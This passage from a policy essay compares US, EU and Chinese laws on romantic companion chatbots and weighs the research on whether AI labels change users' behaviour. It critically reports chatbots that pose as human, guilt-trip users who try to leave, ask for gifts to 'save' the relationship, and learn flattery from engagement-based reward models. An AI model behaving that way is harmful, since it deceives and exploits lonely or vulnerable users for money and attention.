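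Earlier drafts were much stricter. One version required a notice at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that. It also required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In July 2025 the bill still restricted "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally, as the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) shows. The final law dropped all of these provisions for adults and kept the three-hour reminder only for users the company knew to be minors.

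SB 243 lets someone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. The $1,000 minimum makes a case much more practical for Paul, whose $60 loss on 600 messages would hardly pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a missing notice counts once, Paul gets $1,000. If it counts again with every message he sent, he gets $600,000, which seems absurd for a $60 loss.

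New York's law took effect in November 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law covers only systems that do all three. A company could try to avoid it by stopping its character from asking how the user feels, but few people would pay for a romantic chatbot without that feature.

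The New York law has no reasonable-person test, so at the start of an interaction, every user must see a notice that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice is required at most once a day, but if the interaction continues, the notice must appear again at least every three hours. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that users can't sue under it.

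Only the heaviest users will see the three-hour reminder. Character.AI's users typically spent two hours a day on the platform, so even someone who did that in a single sitting would see only the notice at the beginning. For most users, the law therefore requires one notice a day.

Both states also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. These rules cover AI systems, so they don't apply to chat-operator companies such as Texting Factory.

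### The 2026 acts

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on how to do it. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second act on October 28. Both laws are meant to protect people under 18, but they will also affect adults who use romance chatbots, because companies have to find out which users are adults.

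Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For a child, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"
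- using excessive flattery

The company must also switch off notifications and long-term memory by default, and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

No romance app could operate under those rules, so Martin's will check his age. Once it confirms he is an adult, SB 1119 doesn't stop Elena from doing anything on the list. She can tell Martin that she is conscious, that he shouldn't go to bed yet, and that a $5 gift would save their relationship.

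New York's act works in much the same way. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may offer only to users it has verified are adults. The company can't just take a user's word that he is over 18. One of the twelve is the use of personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a user mentioned earlier in the week that his sister was having an operation on Friday, Elena can't ask him about it on Saturday until her company has confirmed that he is an adult.

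The act covers far more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. It exempts tools used inside businesses, as well as customer-service or research tools that can't discuss anything else. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The exceptions in the final act resolve this objection only for tools that stay on their subject, not for general-purpose assistants.

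Here are the main differences between the five American laws for an adult user.

| Law | In force | What an adult gets | Who can enforce it | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | July 2019 | Disclosure, if the seller wants to avoid liability | Mainly public authorities | Possibly claims under unfair competition law |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | A daily notice, repeated every three hours | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
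| California SB 243 | January 2026 | A notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Injured users | Actual loss or $1,000 per violation |
| New York 2026 act | January 2027 | An age check | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus refunds and profits |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | An age check, or the protections for children | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Up to $15,000 per affected child |

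California's companion-chatbot laws will apparently protect children less in the first half of 2027 than they do now. SB 1119 deletes the duties towards known minors in SB 243, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the deletion should apply from January 1, 2027, but the new protections for children don't start until July 1.

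### Congress and the president

Congress has done little to regulate AI, and President Trump has warned states not to do it themselves, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself can't overturn a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

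The GUARD Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require regular reminders to every user that the chatbot is not human. A national rule like this would spare companies from following different definitions in each state, but it could leave users worse off if it replaced state laws and took away the right to sue that SB 243 gives them.

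### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act addresses the two main worries about romance chatbots, hidden identity and manipulation, in separate articles. Article 50, which the act set to apply from August 2, 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction. The requirement doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

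The exception might apply from the start on an app called "AI Girlfriend", but it plainly wouldn't on a dating app that advertises real people. It is harder to judge on services like Facebook Messenger, where human friends and AI characters appear in the same list of chats. A well-informed user would probably have understood that Big sis Billie was a chatbot, but Bue Wongbandue didn't. Under the act's introductory text, companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but only if the system is also meant to interact with those people.

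Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that talked a widower into spending his savings might meet all of these conditions. The "one more thing" reply to a goodbye, which took up about a minute and a half of users' time, almost certainly doesn't, even if a company sends it millions of times.

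The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of this gap. The European Commission's 2025 public consultation on it covered dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. These are problems of consumer law, which doesn't normally require proof of significant harm to each person.

China has gone furthest in regulating users' relationships with chatbots. Its national rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred companies from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or cause addiction. It required an easy way to leave and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited companies from obstructing users who wanted to leave, which would have ruled out a chatbot responding to a goodbye by pretending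 to grab the user's arm.

However, the draft also required companies to watch for signs of emotional dependence, which means analysing people's private conversations with a partner. The withdrawals around the time the rules took effect show that a law meant to protect attached users can also take their companions away.

### One dating bot and one declared partner

Suppose Paul and Martin both live where a given law applies. Paul still believes that Elena is a woman, and Martin has read the notice.

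| Rule | Paul's dating app | Martin's companion app |
|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Illegal if a prosecutor can prove the seller's intent and deception about content | Legal, because the company disclosed the bot |
| SB 243 | Illegal without a notice, and Paul can sue | Probably no further notice needed |
| New York companion law | Illegal without a notice | A notice every day he uses it |
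| 2026 acts | An age check, then few limits | An age check, then few limits |
| EU Article 50 | Illegal | Legal if the notice was clear |
| EU Article 5 | Illegal if it causes significant harm | Illegal if it causes significant harm |

Almost every rule applies to Paul's app, whose company was probably committing fraud already. A company that hides its software from Apple's reviewers won't add a notice because California requires one. The newer laws help mainly by making the case easier to prove. A prosecutor in New York needs to show only that the software fits the definition of a companion and that the notice was missing, and doesn't need evidence that someone planned to deceive customers.

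But the company could avoid all of these laws by going back to hired writers. A chat operator who writes Elena's messages isn't an AI system, so Paul could rely only on the general consumer law that applied to Ashley Madison.

The American laws require little for Martin beyond what his app already does. None requires Elena to tell the truth when an adult sincerely asks whether she is human. Both 2026 acts restrict lying about this to children, but the restriction ends once a user passes an age check, which a confused man of 76 would do easily.

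### What a label changes

A notice is worth requiring only if it changes what people feel or do. Researchers can test this by showing people the same messages with different labels.

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. Replies from a language model made them feel more heard than replies from a person did. But people felt less heard when the label said a reply came from AI, whoever had written it.

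Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of penalty in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Participants rated replies written by language models as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which make up most of what a romantic persona writes. Kleinert and colleagues' results on closeness are consistent with this.

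The best evidence on how disclosure affects purchases comes from a field experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a financial company in Asia. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as the company's skilled staff. When the chatbot said it was a chatbot before the conversation began, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

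Of every 100 people who would have bought from the undisclosed chatbot, only about 20 would have bought from the same chatbot if it had been labeled. This supports a premise of the consent argument, that the false belief decides the purchase. The exact figure won't carry over to flirtation, because people who get an unexpected call about a loan have an easy reason to hang up on a machine, and people are much more used to chatbots now. But someone looking for a partner has an even stronger reason to care whether they are talking to a person.

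The drop in sales was smaller when the chatbot identified itself late in the process. SB 243 doesn't set a time for the notice, so a dating service might let Elena charm a man for a week before showing it to him. A law that required the notice before the first payment, on the same screen as the price, would prevent this.

Labels only work if people notice and believe them. In the loneliness experiment by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, most participants who were told that their chatbot was a person didn't believe it. People may also doubt a true label, particularly when the chatbot contradicts it, as Big sis Billie did after its notice had scrolled off the screen.

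### Reminding people who already know

These experiments compare people who think they are talking to a person with people who know they are talking to a chatbot. Martin already knows, so he learns nothing new from the daily notice New York requires, but it is unclear whether the notice affects him in other ways.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who backed the companion law, told Gothamist that disclosure works (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). He argues that people can know something is an AI and still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before they become attached.

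Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue the opposite in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They say reminders are unlikely to prevent attachment, because people become attached to chatbots they know are not human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so can't gossip or judge them. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person could make the loneliness worse. It could do serious harm if it appeared while the user was describing thoughts of suicide.

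Research on attachment supports the first part of their argument. Participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached to a language model that nobody claimed was human, and Replika's users grieved for companions they had bought knowing they were AI. There is less evidence for the second part. At least one user in a study of overreliance felt sad that they were confiding in an AI because they had no one else, so that thought can hurt. But the user had the thought without any reminder, and nobody knows how often a short notice prompts it or how long the sadness lasts.

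Defenders of reminders can reply that the law has to cover users like Bue as well as users like Martin. Someone who is confused, drunk or recovering from a stroke may not remember last week's notice, so each daily notice can be new information to him, while Martin loses only a second or two. If one user in 1,000 is in Bue's position, the company shows 999 unnecessary notices to reach him, which is acceptable if the notice works and hurts nobody else. The reply is much weaker if even a few of the other 999 are in crisis.

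This supports a notice at the start of a conversation more than one in the middle. At the start, the user hasn't said anything painful, and a man who is about to pack a suitcase gets the information when he can still use it. A timed reminder appears whether the user is flirting or describing a funeral. New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours, so a company can show it earlier, during a calm part of the conversation. The company could also add that a person in distress deserves a human listener and explain how to reach one.

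Reminders could also be about something the user doesn't already know. Martin hasn't forgotten that Elena is software, but he may not realise that it is one in the morning or that he has spent $18 since dinner. If he turns down a weekend away because he thinks Elena would be lonely, it would help him more to read that the company has no evidence that she minds his absence than to read "You are not communicating with a human".

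A company could find out which of these messages helps by randomly assigning them to long-term users and asking those users a month later about their sleep, spending and mood. Lawmakers in New York and California set the three-hour interval without such evidence. They could require companies that already run constant engagement tests to collect it.

### Banning manipulative design

Since disclosure does little for users who already know they are talking to a chatbot, some lawmakers have tried to control what the chatbot does. Such laws have proved much harder to pass than disclosure laws. In 2025 a California bill, AB 1064, sought to ban "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Legislators narrowed the bill, but Newsom still vetoed it because it might have kept children from using conversational chatbots at all (DLA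 Piper, 2025). SB 1119, which Newsom signed a year later, replaced the general ban with a list of specific behaviours.

Vague terms are the main problem with such bans. The technology trade group CCIA opposed New York's 2026 act, arguing that its "vague and subjective definitions" would leave companies unsure what to do and discourage useful AI for young people. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, also argued that the act should cover only children under 13. The complaint about vagueness is fair in places. For example, the act restricts "flattery or sycophancy", but it is hard to tell whether a compliment such as "You're the most patient man I know" is flattery without knowing the person it describes.

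Free speech is another obstacle, since the Garcia ruling left open whether a chatbot's output is protected. A state that barred a fictional girlfriend from telling an adult user she would miss him would be restricting part of a story he chose, and it would need a very good reason.

Some of the rules on California's list avoid most of these problems, and there is no obvious reason to apply them only to minors. One bans asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". It targets a sales pitch, which governments can regulate more freely than fiction, and a regulator can recognise a violation by reading it. If the rule covered adults, Elena could still tell Martin that she loved him, but she couldn't threaten to leave unless he bought her a gift. It might also cover the AI boyfriend on BIMOBIMO who blocked a woman during arguments, although the company would say that it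 had only set a daily message limit.

A rule that a chatbot must accept a goodbye would be similarly easy to check, because a regulator could cheaply repeat the audit by De Freitas and his colleagues. The rule could limit how often milder replies such as "You're leaving already?" appear, or cover only replies that ignore the goodbye, threaten the user or hold something back.

### Auditing what the company rewards

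A list of banned phrases won't stop a model from learning new ones. If a reward model scores replies by whether the user keeps talking, and the law bans guilt trips, the chatbot's next version will probably use more cliffhangers. An auditor could examine the score itself and ask what the company counts as success, which versions of the chatbot it compared, and whether it kept one because users stayed longer even though they were no happier.

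SB 1119 requires independent audits, but only of risks to children. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers nearly every company that mainly sells companionship. Companies must publish a short summary of the results, but the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it.

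Companies object that audits expose trade secrets, so the act lets them restrict what auditors can copy or take away. A more serious difficulty is that a harmful training goal can look harmless. A company could stop training on message counts and train on hearts or thumbs-up instead, but the experiments at Meta suggest that this would teach the chatbot to flatter. An auditor would need to compare those ratings with something the company doesn't control, such as whether users later regret the time and money they spent.

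### Refunds

The most useful remedy for Paul would be a refund of his $60. A law could require any seller that charged for contact with an undisclosed bot to return everything the customer spent on it. The customer wouldn't have to prove distress, and the seller wouldn't keep more money by being caught later.

SB 243 comes close to this, but Paul has to discover the deception and sue. Most customers of undisclosed bots never find out. They would get refunds only if a regulator obtained the seller's records and the money went back automatically to the cards they had used. New York's 2026 act already lets the attorney general seek refunds and the seller's profits, but only when the seller breaks the rules that protect minors.

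A refund makes less sense for Martin, who got what he paid for. He would gain more from the right to cancel in one step, get back unused credits and take his chat history with him. These rights would reduce the company's power to raise the price once he was attached.

### Age checks and privacy

Age checks keep children away from sexual and romantic chatbots, but everyone else loses some privacy. Adults have to prove their age to a company that may then store their fantasies, and a leak could link those fantasies to the proof of age. The dispute over Character.AI's chat histories shows that users can't be sure who will hold their conversations in the future.

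The two states limit this risk in different ways. California relies first on a signal of the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, so the app doesn't need to see a passport. New York requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information immediately after the check. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies have little time to prepare, since the act takes effect about nine weeks after Hochul signed it.

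The California method seems better for adults, because the company running the romance app learns less about them. It is also easier to get around, for example when a child uses a parent's phone. Neither method protects users who pass the age check.

### App stores, model suppliers and sellers abroad

New York's 2026 act applies to violators "within or outside the state". It also lets courts hold related companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid paying. This might work against a foreign company with an American subsidiary. It would do little against the studio behind ROMI and LUMA, which is in China and could close one app and open another.

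The studio depended on companies that American authorities can reach. Apple and Google distributed its apps, payment firms collected the money and AI companies supplied the models. Because the studio hid features from the original reviewers, a law could make app stores test dating apps after approval as well as before. Stores could also hold back part of a new dating app's income for a few months to fund refunds. Honest small developers would find that expensive, and it would give Apple and Google even more power over them. Stores also couldn't hold back payments made outside them.

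California's 2018 law took the opposite approach by exempting companies that provide online platforms. The exemption made sense when the worry was that a social network would have to police every account, but it is harder to justify for a store that takes a commission on each sale and has received a detailed warning.

Lawmakers could give model suppliers a narrower duty to build in the honesty about being AI that Gausen and colleagues recommend. This would have helped some of the studio's users, who evidently had doubts. But it wouldn't bind a seller who downloads an open model and trains the honesty out of it. Such a seller would have to pay for its own computers and expertise, while the studio could buy access to Claude.

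Suppliers already enforce rules faster than states do. Anthropic acted against the studio without waiting for a court. But it did so voluntarily and decided how much to publish, and none of these laws gives the 25,000 or more people who had written to the studio's personas a right to hear about it from Anthropic.
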